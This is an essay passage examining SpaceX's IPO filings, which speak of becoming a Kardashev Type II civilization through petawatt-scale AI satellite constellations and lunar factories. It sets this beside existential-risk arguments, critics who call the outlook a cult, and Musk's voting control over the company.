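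The language appeared first in SpaceX's application to launch a million satellites that would serve as data centres for AI. The application called them "a first step toward becoming a Kardashev Type II civilization", according to Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities*. The filing for investors defines that as "a civilization that harnesses the full energy output of our Sun", and calls the Sun the only truly scalable answer to AI's energy needs. *The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX’s IPO Documents* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the filing also describes factories on the Moon that would help build a petawatt-scale constellation of AI satellites, and that SpaceX admits the plan relies on technologies that don't exist yet.

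A petawatt is 10¹⁵ watts, about 50 times what humanity uses now. Adding it would take us from 0.73 to 0.90 on the Kardashev scale, still short of Sagan's Type I. The Sun's output is about 380 billion times greater than a petawatt, so calling the petawatt "a first step" is fair.

SpaceX's IPO filing uses a more traditional idea of existential risk than e/acc does. City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* quotes its warning that reliance on one planet is "a single point of failure and carries existential risk". SpaceX adds, "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs." Bostrom would recognize this fear of extinction, which puts human survival first. The company's mission statement, quoted in Fortune (2026), is vaguer about who is to survive, because machines could fulfil its promise "to extend the light of consciousness to the stars" without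 us.

Phillips reports that the filing puts the probability of existential risk at one if we stay on Earth. That is true over a long enough period, since the brightening Sun will probably boil the oceans in about a billion years. But without a date, that probability is little help in judging urgency. By the same standard, a civilization on Mars is certain to die, which is why Greaves counted only premature extinction.

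The energy writer Robert Bryce (2026) calls Kardashev's idea "obviously true", because the more energy a society can harness, the more advanced it can become. He is careful not to claim that energy guarantees progress. He also points out that Musk's rockets and AI plans depend for now on natural gas, which is finite.

Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, attacks the whole outlook. She argues that much of SpaceX's pitch depends on the claim that the industry is about to create superhuman AI, and that this claim comes from a "cult" whose members expect such machines to carry the light of consciousness and eventually succeed *Homo sapiens*. She thinks the group's final aim is to automate away human labour and agency and replace democracy with rule by the rich. The filing's remark about dinosaurs doesn't fit the charge that Musk wants people gone. The charge of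 welcoming a successor fits Verdon better than Musk. Calling Verdon's view a cult doesn't show that it is wrong, though it may be.

Her concern about power is easier to document. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Musk "will be able to control the outcome of matters requiring shareholder approval", because one class of shares carries ten votes each. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) offered Europeans up to 55,555,555 one-vote shares at no more than $162 each, about $9 billion in all. If the petawatt constellation worked, a company controlled by one man would use 50 times as much power as humanity uses today. Verdon told his interviewers that he wants Musk to have competitors, but civilization would rank just as high on the Kardashev scale without them.
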